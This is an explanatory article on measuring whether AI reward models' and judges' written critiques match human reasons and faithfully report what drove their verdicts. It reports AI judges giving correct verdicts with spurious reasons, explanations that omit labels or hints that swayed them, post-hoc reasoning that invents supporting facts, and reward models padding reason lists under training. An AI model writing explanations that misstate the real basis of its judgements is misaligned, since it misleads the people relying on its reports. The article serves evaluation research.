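The fourth reason on the list is a fault in B, the response that the reviewers preferred. This is because GPT-5 is instructed to keep only problems and errors, so it lists faults in both responses rather than what decided the verdict. If a reviewer chose a response because it was funny, the list omits that reason, and a model that gives the same reason gets no credit for it. All the faults count equally, so the hashtags matter as much as the missing product name.

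### What a score of 0.4 means

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Models with more accurate verdicts generally had higher rationale consistency, but some with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. The newest models named in the comparison are from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

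Two checks suggest that the ranking is fairly stable. Replacing the evaluator, a Qwen model, with DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the models' average scores (R² = 0.983, where 1 means one set of scores perfectly predicts the other). The ranking on HelpSteer3-Atomic also largely carried over to CW-Atomic, which has different annotators and a different kind of task (Spearman's ρ = 0.85, where 1 means an identical order).

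Both checks on MetaJudge compare averages, which can agree even if the evaluators disagree about many individual matches. Evaluators can also share a bias. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a test of critiques written by models that handle images, found that GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to longer, more elaborate critiques. Neither check compares the evaluator's matches with a person's.

The score of 0.4 is hard to interpret on its own. The models may give only five reasons, but this limit explains little of the shortfall. They can recover at most 5/7, or 71%, of a list of seven human reasons, but the lists average 4.37 reasons, so the best possible score is still at least about 0.90, however the lengths are distributed.

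The lack of a human baseline matters more. Each list pools several reviewers' comments, and nobody measured how much of it one reviewer would recover. The list for an example about the television series *Continuum* has four reasons. Judging by the comments printed in the paper, one reviewer supplied two of them and two others supplied one each. Scored against the pooled list, they would get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. They might have thought of more reasons if asked for five, but 0.4 could be close to what an individual expert would score.

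GPT-5 also drops statements that contradict each other, which makes the reviewers seem to agree more than they did. Rationale consistency is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often their reasons are right.

### Right verdicts with reasons that don't match

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures spurious correctness, the share of a model's correct verdicts whose reasons fail to match a reference explanation. In the paper's example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user about anxiety and the amygdala. A reward model correctly picks the sympathetic response, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easy to scan.

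Gemini-3-Pro judges whether the reasons match. It reads the prompt, both responses, the reference and the critique, works out which points in the reference were decisive, and checks whether the critique names them. The result is a pass or a fail. If a model gets $C$ of $N$ verdicts right, and the critiques for $M$ of those pass, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} \qquad \text{spurious correctness} = \frac{C - M}{C} \qquad \text{right on both counts} = \frac{M}{N}$$

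and the third number equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). RRM-32B, a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, was right in 74.7% of the comparisons from HelpSteer3, and 59.0% of those verdicts were spurious. That leaves 0.747 × 0.410 = 0.306, which agrees with the 30.6% in the paper. In 1,000 comparisons, it would give about 747 correct verdicts, but only 306 with matching reasons.

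The last column of the table comes from PPE-Preference, a dataset that records which response people preferred but not why.

| Model | HelpSteer3: correct verdicts (%) | HelpSteer3: spurious (%) | HelpSteer3: right on both (%) | PPE-Preference: spurious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 6.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5-thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 | 8.7 |
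| GPT-5-chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 | 19.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, the best and worst of these models differ by less than six percentage points when only their verdicts are scored, but by 43 points when their reasons must match too. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have about the same verdict accuracy, yet Lai and colleagues found that a policy trained with RRM-32B got worse while one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

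They also write that models which reason at length before answering have markedly lower rates of spurious correctness. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose thinking version had a higher rate than its chat version on all three datasets in the study (29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3).

### References written by one of the contestants

Gemini-3-Pro got the best score, but it also wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Its references for HelpSteer3 are based on human reviews, though. It merged three reviewers' comments into one explanation and was instructed to treat their findings as fact.

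PPE-Preference and RewardBench2 contain no comments to merge, so Lai and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Pro the correct label and told it to explain why that response was better, without deciding the winner itself. If it found no material difference, it had to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. These references are themselves after-the-fact justifications. If a reference cites formatting, a critique that praises the bullet points passes, even though Lai and colleagues wanted to catch that kind of reason.

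When Gemini-3-Pro judged the PPE-Preference comparisons without seeing the labels, it agreed with them only 62.7% of the time. So for more than a third of the dataset, it wrote a reference in favour of a response it had not picked itself. Other models that gave the labelled verdict in those cases had to match the argument in that reference. Gemini-3-Pro's own rate of 1.6% excludes these cases because the measure covers only correct verdicts.

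To check Gemini-3-Pro's judgements against human ones, the researchers took 53 comparisons from HelpSteer3 in which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict and asked people whether its reasons agreed with the reference. Against their decisions, Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 of 0.90. If people approved about 60% of the critiques, as Gemini-3-Pro did on the complete dataset, a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of about 0.75, so 0.90 is good but less impressive than it looks. The result suggests that Gemini-3-Pro can recognise when another model's critique matches the reference. The check didn't test how well it judges its own critiques, and people weren't asked whether the references were right, including those that Gemini-3-Pro wrote from labels.

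Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that strict matching might reject a valid explanation that differs from the reference. They think this is rare because strong models mostly agree with the references. GPT-5-thinking and Claude-Sonnet-4.5-thinking, which come from other companies than Gemini-3-Pro, support this, since they fail the match on only about 12% of their correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini-3-Pro's own result doesn't, because it is agreeing with itself. MetaJudge, which uses different evaluators, also places Gemini-3-Pro among the strongest models, so its high rank is believable, but the size of its lead is not well established.

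The choice of judge affects individual decisions more than the stable averages in the MetaJudge study might suggest. Lai and colleagues compared the decisions of four open-weight judges with those of Gemini-3-Pro. On HelpSteer3, even the closest match, GPT-OSS-120B, had an F1 of 0.84 against Gemini-3-Pro's decisions.

### Why the numbers differ so much

R-Align and MetaJudge both draw on HelpSteer3. In R-Align, Gemini-3-Pro's reasons pass for 94% of its correct verdicts, yet in MetaJudge no model recovers much more than 40% of the human reasons. These results are compatible because a critique can pass in R-Align by naming the decisive fault, whereas in MetaJudge it loses credit for every minor fault it omits.

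Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, evaluated the same reward model's critiques in two ways, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Only 17.1% of the model's correct verdicts had critiques that did not agree with the reviewers' core argument. But its F1 against the human critiques, which counts every reason in both the model's and the human critiques, was 19.4% on the comparisons that all the tested models got right. The critiques therefore look mostly sound by the first measure alone and mostly wrong by the second.

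Scores also depend on who writes the reference reasons. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter reward model recovered 79.6% of the reference reasons on another test built from HelpSteer3. A Qwen model wrote those references, and a related Qwen model wrote the reward model's training examples. Some of the agreement therefore probably comes from a shared way of describing differences between responses, and the figure can't be compared with the 40% in MetaJudge.

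### Reasons that are missing from the reference

Rationale consistency measures only recall. If o3 had also falsely claimed that response B contains a spelling mistake, its score would still have been 0.75. The limit of five reasons gives some protection, because a false reason takes up a place that a true one could have filled. Without such a limit, models learn to pad their lists. When Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to recover reference reasons and removed the cap on how many could count, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per comparison instead of 3.3.

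R-Align is stricter because it instructs the judge to fail a critique that invents reasons. But a pass or fail verdict can't show how many of the reasons were false.

Li and colleagues add a form of precision. A model marks each key point in the reference as matched, missing or misstated by the critique. With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated,

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so a misstated point costs twice as much as a missing one. A critique that matches two of four points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. This still leaves a gap. The marks apply only to points in the reference, so an invented complaint about something else, such as the spelling in B, costs nothing.

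Another option is to count every unmatched reason as an error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that does this by dividing the number of matches by the number of reasons the model gave. Invented complaints then lower the score, but so do true ones that the reviewers didn't mention.

In an example from the MetaJudge paper, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and response A assumes the user means Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5 objected that the response overlooks Douglas Hurd, another of Thatcher's ministers. A human reviewer had also pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the step that turned the reviews into a list of reasons discarded the remark as extraneous. GPT-5 gave all three reasons that remained on the list, so its rationale consistency was perfect. The stricter count would treat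 its fourth reason, the objection about Douglas Hurd, as a mistake and lower its precision to 0.75.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also has a second prompt that uses no reference, in which a language model checks a critique against the two responses, much as Sun and colleagues prefer. This approach can credit a good reason that nobody else thought of and reject an invented one, but it depends on the judge being able to tell without help whether a reason is true. A judge that doesn't count characters will accept o3-mini's claim about the limit, and a judge that shares the reward model's blind spots will approve its errors. Human references at least add information from outside the models, so the two kinds of check work best together.

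### Correct reasons and real reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean right verdicts with wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves as its developers want during training in order to conceal different aims. The MetaJudge experiments don't test for hidden aims, and an ordinary shortcut is enough to explain o3-mini's answer, since tidy formatting often accompanies a better response.

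Lai and colleagues call the share of comparisons that are right on both counts the "fidelity score", a name that can mislead in a similar way. The score measures how often a model's reasons agree with a reference, not whether they faithfully describe the computation that produced its verdict.

Agreement with human reasons is evidence that a critique is correct, because several experts are unlikely to have invented the same fault. But it doesn't indicate whether the critique is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons for its choice. If o3-mini preferred response B for its emoji and heading, its critique faithfully described a poor judgement but scored 0. And o3 could have chosen B for its layout, listed the faults that reviewers usually mention, and still scored 0.75. The prompt makes this more likely because it tells the model to predict which response human experts will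 favour. A model that knows how reviewers argue can do this well, whatever the reasons for its own choice.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model only to match the human reasons, with no reward for the right verdict, it began to give verdicts inconsistent with the reasons it had just listed.

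## Whether critiques report what drove the score

A reward model can't have based its verdict on its critique if the two contradict each other. Most critiques agree with their verdicts, but agreement doesn't show that a critique reports what drove the score. To find out, researchers have to change something and see whether the score changes with it.

### Why a good fit proves little

A verdict can depend on a critique that is itself unfaithful. Suppose a reward model is inclined towards a low score before it writes anything, because the library summary is short. It then complains about the wrong month, because such complaints accompanied low scores in its training data, and marks "reopens in May" as poor. Replacing the complaint with praise might remove the mark, so the mark does depend on the critique. But the critique doesn't mention the summary's length, which led to the complaint.

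*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how outcome-only training allows critiques that don't report what drove the score. The reward models it studies list criteria, judge which of two responses is better on each one (or call a tie), and then give a final preference. A model that favours response A for its length or style can call A better on every criterion and still earn the full reward whenever A is the labelled winner. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues train a separate model to compare the responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the other criteria or the final preference. This can expose a judgement that only echoes the final preference. However, it tests whether the judgement is correct, and a correct judgement may still have played no part in the final preference.

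Span maps have the same weakness. Text2Grad's reward model learned from GPT-4o to write maps that match its own critiques, so the two will usually match whether or not the critiques are faithful. Agreement with human reasons doesn't show that a critique is faithful either. Wang and colleagues, who measured this agreement, write that a judge's reasoning often justifies a biased decision without having caused it.

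*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument formally for models that drive cars. Such a model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then outputs a path. The researchers define five yes-or-no checks of consistency between these stages, and a model passes only if all five succeed. They prove that a model whose written reasoning fully determines its path must pass, provided the checks are perfect. But a model can also pass if it computes the path directly from the camera images and writes consistent reasoning beside it. Changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" in the reasoning would expose such a model if the car still drove straight on.

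Their standard is stricter than faithfulness as defined for critiques, because it requires everything relevant to pass through the text. A critique can name the real cause of a score even if the reward model also used the response directly.

### Origins in chain-of-thought research

A critique written before a verdict is a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) traces tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness back to two papers from 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, showed that hidden cues often influenced a model's answers but were left out of its written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham and colleagues, introduced measures such as early answering, in which a model has to answer before its reasoning is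 complete. If it gives the same answer as it does with the full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't determine that answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length, which seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

Researchers can test a reward model by changing the response, the critique, or irrelevant information shown beside the response. Most experiments so far use judges, which are language models prompted to compare responses. A judge does the same job as a generative reward model but usually hasn't been trained for it, so the results may not carry over exactly to reward models.

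### Changing irrelevant cues

Tapwal and colleagues kept pairs of summaries fixed and changed only the labels attached to them. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. When two people compared 100 such pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The displayed labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences. There were five conditions:

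- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the summaries carry their assigned labels.
- **Flip:** the labels are exchanged.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges with no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides under the exchanged labels and then sees the original ones.

(For two paraphrases by one language model, the "true" labels are of course partly false.)

The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model picked summary 1 when asked for a verdict and a short explanation across 1,000 comparisons.

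| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Tapwal and colleagues measure the movement towards the summary that the labels favour as

$$\text{LDS} = \max(0,\; p_{\text{labelled}} - p_{\text{blind}})$$

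where $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks that summary. For Llama under Truth, this is 0.86 − 0.47 = 0.39. A second measure, label anchoring, divides LDS by the total of all increases, including any towards the other summary or a tie. It is 1 for Llama because summary 1 was the only outcome that became more common. Anchoring alone can mislead, since a shift of a few verdicts in a thousand can also score close to 1.

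Adding labels changed the verdicts by more than sampling noise could explain in 1,000 comparisons, although the paper gives no confidence intervals. But which summary the labels favoured seems to have mattered much less. Exchanging the labels should have turned a preference for summary 1 into one for summary 2, yet three of the judges picked summary 1 exactly as often under Flip as under Truth. The paper's main text reports almost no anchoring under Flip, while its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring to the label. By the paper's definition, the exchanged labels favour summary 2, so the judges moved against them. Perhaps any label made these judges favour the summary numbered 1, but that is hard to explain too, because the paper says the order of presentation was random.

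The judges' dependence on labels also had limits. When both summaries were the same text under different labels, judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons. The paper doesn't name the prompting method for this check. It is unlikely to be the one in the table, which never produced a tie in any other condition although its prompt allowed one. A judge that has to choose between two equally good summaries must base the choice on something other than quality, so these experiments probably overstate how much a label would matter if one summary were clearly better.

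### What the explanations did when the cues changed

To study explanations separately from verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues selected cases in which the verdict stayed the same under Flip, and measured how far the explanation had moved. They convert both explanations into vectors and calculate

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(\text{explanation}_1,\, \text{explanation}_2)}{2}$$

which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for opposite ones. They report averages of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that judges substantially rewrote their explanations. By this formula, a distance of 0.75 needs a cosine of −0.5, so the vectors would have to point in largely opposite directions. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, and the paper may have calculated the figure differently.

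Another measure scores an explanation 1 if its vector is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label, and 0 otherwise. Scores averaged about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the others. Random wording might average 0.5, so these numbers don't show that the explanations followed the labels. Scoring explanations written without labels would have provided a baseline.

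Neither measure records whether a judge's explanations cite the label. *The Silent Judge* (2025) measures both how often verdicts flip when cues are swapped and how often explanations acknowledge the cue. Judges favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950), and responses attributed to people over those attributed to language models. Responses of unknown origin ranked last. The explanations did not mention these labels. This is more direct evidence of unfaithfulness, because a biased judge would still be faithful if its explanations cited the cues that changed its verdicts.

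The opposite experiment changes something that should matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a judge assess answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, against a written criterion, then used a language model to reverse the criterion's meaning while leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. Some of the reversals may have been faulty, since the researchers' manual check was only qualitative. Still, if a verdict stays the same when its criterion is reversed, an explanation that cites the criterion probably doesn't give the real reason.

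### Evidence before the preference

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting a passage to support each note, but gives no verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The scores determine the verdict.

With this method, the judges called a tie in 816 to 937 of 1,000 comparisons. No label condition changed the share of verdicts for either summary by more than about one percentage point. The remaining verdicts were split about evenly between the two summaries. Under Truth, for example, Gemma picked summary 1 in 39 cases and summary 2 in 36. In the Reveal-After condition, 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the judges saw the original labels, compared with 76% to 85% for direct verdicts. Part of that difference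 may come from asking the judges again, since no control group saw the same labels twice.

Asking for criteria without locking any evidence worked much less well. Without labels, judges prompted this way called far more ties than direct judges, but they mostly stopped once labels appeared. Under Truth, Mistral's choices of summary 1 rose from 206 to 920. These judges were also the most easily influenced by padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 9% to 14% of these judges' verdicts moved towards the longer summary, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and at most 2% for Proof-Before-Preference. Between 48% and 70% of their explanations used language that fitted the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. A list of criteria can therefore give a judge more ways to justify a bias. The printed prompt for this method also puts the verdict before the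 explanation, so the written reasons may have come too late to affect the verdict.

It is unclear how much of the benefit of Proof-Before-Preference comes from locking the evidence and how much from the judge calling ties more often. On near-identical summaries, a tie is usually right, and a judge that always called one would be unaffected by labels. The experiments don't include pairs with a small but real difference, which a reward model would need to detect. The locked notes could also be unfaithful, because the judge can see the labels while choosing what to quote.

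The paper acknowledges that it covers only summaries, reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and uses explanation measures that may change with the scoring method. It also describes insensitivity to cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge could ignore every label and still misreport which feature of the text decided its verdict.

### Editing the response

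Testing that feature requires changing the text. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, do this for conventional reward models, which output only a number. A separate language model, the explainer, reads two responses and suggests behaviours that may have earned one of them the higher score, such as answering the question directly. A third model then makes two edits:

1. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response. The score should rise.
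2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.

With $r$ for the reward model's score, $y^L$ and $y^H$ for the two responses, and $m$ for the behaviour, an explanation passes both edits if

$$r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H) < 0$$

The researchers also used these results to train the explainer. They first trained it to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, then sampled several explanations for each pair of responses and tested them. Finally, they used DPO to make its explanations more like those that passed both edits and less like those that didn't. The trained explainer produces explanations without running any edits. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both edits on 300 new pairs. Contrastive Explanations is an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

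| Reward model | Contrastive Explanations | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B, imitation only | Qwen3-4B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

An explainer with 4 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o after training on the reward model's responses to edits. For RM-Mistral, He and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The advantage over GPT-4o averaged 6.3 percentage points, and the confidence intervals excluded zero each time.

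Even after this training, more than half of the explanations failed at least one edit, though not always because the reward model ignored the behaviour they named. Before editing, a language model checks whether the behaviour distinguishes the two responses, and the method discards explanations that fail this check. Discarded explanations seem to count as failures, because the trained explainers' percentages for FsfairX fit a denominator of 900, or three explanations for each pair. Some of the improvement may therefore come from describing the responses better. Consistent with this, when a language model had to guess the higher-scoring response from an explanation alone, its accuracy for FsfairX rose from 74% before DPO to 92% afterwards.

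One pair shows a faithful explanation of a bad preference. A user asked for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is −1. One response set out its steps and arrived at 24, while the other just gave 4. Both were wrong, but RM-Mistral scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6, so the explainer had correctly identified that the reward model was rewarding them. He and colleagues later use such findings to make reward models less biased.

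### When an edit changes too much

The test assumes that an edit changes only the named behaviour. He and colleagues asked two language models to rate how well the edits on 50 pairs met this assumption, and the average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10. One of the raters, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits. The paper's examples suggest that edits with high ratings can still change other things.

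In one of them, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response is muddled and refers to cattle having "wings or the ability to fly". The edit adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rises from 0.3 to 3.0. The rise may be due to the clear, correct statement rather than its position. The edit to the higher-scoring response moves the answer after the explanation but also rewords both, and either change could have lowered the score.

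In another example, the behaviour is asking which kind of waves the user means. The edit replaces an irrelevant question about the moon with a question about types of waves. The score rises by 2.5, but removing the irrelevant question could have caused the rise. Deleting the equivalent request from the better response is a cleaner edit, and it lowers the score by only 0.3, less than 4% of the 8.8-point gap between the two original responses. This edit still passes because the test counts any change in the right direction.

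A useful control would be an unrelated edit of similar size to the same response. When rating the quality of rewriting, He and colleagues included random edits, but they didn't report how often those edits passed the score test. If an edit raised or lowered the score at random, it would pass each half of the test about 50% of the time and both halves about 25%. The paper also mentions a method by Reber and colleagues (2024) that corrects for imperfect edits by rewriting twice. The second rewrite restores the original behaviour, so both texts being compared come from the rewriting model and share its style.

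### Editing the critique

Editing a response shows what the score depends on, but not whether the written critique had any part in producing it. That requires editing the critique, and different edits answer different questions:

- Cutting the critique short shows whether its later sentences affect the score.
- Replacing a complaint with praise, or a true claim with a false one, shows whether the score follows the critique.
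- Swapping in an equally harsh critique of another response shows whether the score follows the claims or only the tone.

The MM-RLHF experiment came close to this by replacing the reward model's own critiques with reference critiques, and it showed that the score depended on the critique. But the score would also have depended on the critique if it had been written to fit an earlier preference, as in the case of the short library summary.

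*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges instructed to give only a verdict, with no explanation. Most became less consistent. On difficult comparisons, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed stable or improved slightly. Explanations therefore seem to help weaker judges stay consistent, though the strongest may not need them. The test is rough because a new instruction changes more than the critique, and better consistency doesn't show which claims affected the verdict.

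Researchers can also look for a verdict inside the network before the model writes its reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does this for models that answer questions. It averages the internal activations that precede each of two answers and uses the direction of the difference between the averages as a probe. The probe could predict the final answer before the chain of thought began. Pushing the activations along that direction made the model change its answer, so the direction was a cause of the answer. The model then wrote reasoning for the new answer. Sometimes it invented facts to support the answer, sometimes the facts it gave didn't support the answer, and often it did both.

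If the same held for reward models, it would confirm that a verdict can come before its critique, but it wouldn't prove that the critique is unfaithful. A reward model might detect the wrong month while reading the summary, become likely to give a low score for that reason, and then accurately cite that error in its critique. Finding out what caused the early verdict would still require editing the response.

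*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) measures how deep in the network a judge's verdict becomes fixed at the point in the text where the judge gives it, not whether a critique drove that verdict. The researchers copied activations at that point from a run with the two answers swapped into the original run. They looked for the shallowest layer at which this changed the verdict in most of the 8 to 12 pairs tested, and found one in 39 of 41 judges. Any critique before the verdict has already had its effect by then, so copying activations at a position before the critique would be a more relevant test of faithfulness.

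### A combined test for span maps

The procedure below is built from these tests and is not a published method. Span maps suit such a test because they show exactly which words the reward model marks as poor. Suppose the reward model marks "reopens in May" as poor in the library summary, with a critique that the phrase is wrong.

1. Sample the critique and span map many times for the original summary. Count how many phrases the reward model marks as poor on average.
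2. Repair only the blamed span, by changing it to "reopens on 14 April".
3. Separately, reword an unblamed span without changing its meaning or quality, for instance by changing "borrowers" to "readers".
4. If there is another likely cause, change only that. To test for length, add a neutral sentence.
5. Score all the versions again, letting the reward model write a new critique each time.
6. Return to the original summary, insert a critique that complains about something else, and see whether the span map follows it.

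The invented numbers in the table are average counts of poor phrases.

| Version of the summary | If the month drove the marks | If length drove the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Month repaired | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unblamed word changed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neutral sentence added | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In the right-hand column, the reward model no longer marks the repaired phrase, but it marks a different one instead. Checking only the repaired phrase would make the critique look faithful. The repair should also have a clearly larger effect than changing the word that wasn't marked. Otherwise, the reward model may just be reacting to any edit.

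Replacing the critique with a different one separately tests whether the score map depends on the critique. If the new critique complains about the return date and the map still marks "reopens in May", the reward model probably finds the wrong month without using the critique. The original critique might still name the right cause, but only because it and the map respond to the same error.

A repair that doesn't raise the score isn't always evidence that the critique is unfaithful. If a summary has two serious faults and either is enough for the lowest score, repairing one won't raise the score, even if the critique was right about it, so the tester should repair both together. An omission has no span to repair, so the tester has to add text instead. Adding the missing sentence about the reading group makes the summary longer, so the control should add an irrelevant sentence of the same length.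 People should check every edit for accidental improvements, and the test should cover many responses because one summary could be unusual.

### Who can grade the explanations

Asking a language model whether an explanation is good takes less effort than these experiments, and language models can detect some faults. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaces one step in correct mathematical solutions with a plausible-looking but illogical version. Judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the type of change. But this tests whether an argument is coherent, and an unfaithful critique can still be coherent.

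Judges can also give good marks to reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), misleading edits to the evidence reduced a Llama model's accuracy on English claims from 80% to 16.84%. A DeepSeek judge's average score for the model's explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The paper suggests that the judge may have missed subtle faults in reasoning, or that the edits weren't challenging enough to expose them. The model may also have reasoned sensibly from false evidence, in which case it deserved some of those marks.

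*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) has a firmer standard for comparison because the decisions it studies come from written rules. Language models explained why seven rule systems, covering computer access and US benefits, had denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. The explanation mentions only the assets. It is true, but a family that reduces its assets and reapplies will be denied again. Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, while keeping the request the same, could reverse the decision. A program can test this exactly by reapplying the rules.

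Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. The table includes AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen valid explanation above an invalid one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Reasons rated 4 or 5 for truth | AUROC when asked whether the reasons are true | AUROC when asked whether acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
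| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The high pass rates are partly justified, since many of the explanations did cite a real reason, though a true explanation isn't necessarily useful. The judges were also poor at assessing truth. Their ratings separated explanations that cited a real reason from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56. Two of the judges did far better when asked about the consequences of acting on an explanation. Arunkumar notes that only the exact check revealed which judges were good enough to answer that question.

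The judges in this study could read the rules. A reward model has no readable rules, so a judge would have to guess whether repairing a span would raise the score, and the AUROC of 0.97 may not hold for reward models. The model's developers can instead repair the span and run the model again, just as Arunkumar's program reapplied the rules.

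## What training does to the critiques

Text2Grad's reward model learned to write critiques by imitating GPT-4o. Many other generative reward models are trained with reinforcement learning. Such a model compares the same two responses several times, writing a critique and a verdict each time, and training makes the outputs that receive a reward more likely. This reward is separate from the scores the model later gives a policy. It can depend on the verdict, the critique or both, and that choice affects the kind of critiques the model learns to write.

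### Rewarding only the verdict

The usual reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model this way on HelpSteer3, its rationale consistency (the share of human reviewers' reasons that it recovers) fell from 0.251 to 0.211. On creative writing, which is outside the training data's domain, it fell from 0.239 to 0.168. A developer watching only the verdict reward would not have noticed the critiques getting worse, because it rose almost exactly as it did for a second model that was also rewarded for its reasons.

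Training also changed the kinds of reasons given. DeepSeek-R1 checked each reason for common faults, and the share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Comments on style alone and claims too vague to check also became more common. Most reasons had cited specific evidence before training, such as the exact location of an error, but afterwards more of them resembled "Response B is more detailed."

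Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that checking evidence takes effort and is only weakly connected to this reward. As an invented example, suppose a reward model can pick the better of two advertisements 75% of the time from their layout, and 77% of the time by counting characters and looking for the product's name. Careful checking then raises the average reward by only 0.02, which is easily lost in the random variation between samples. If two outputs for the same comparison both reach the right verdict, GRPO also gives them the same advantage, whatever reasons they contain. The reward doesn't explicitly penalize effort, but a long check has more steps that can go wrong, and a miscount can overturn a verdict that would have been right based on layout alone.

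A verdict has only two possible values, so a flawed critique often reaches the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model RM-R1. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right answer. Rewarding only the final answer is therefore much safer for training a model to solve mathematics problems than for training one to compare responses.

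### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues' alternative is to multiply two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}$$

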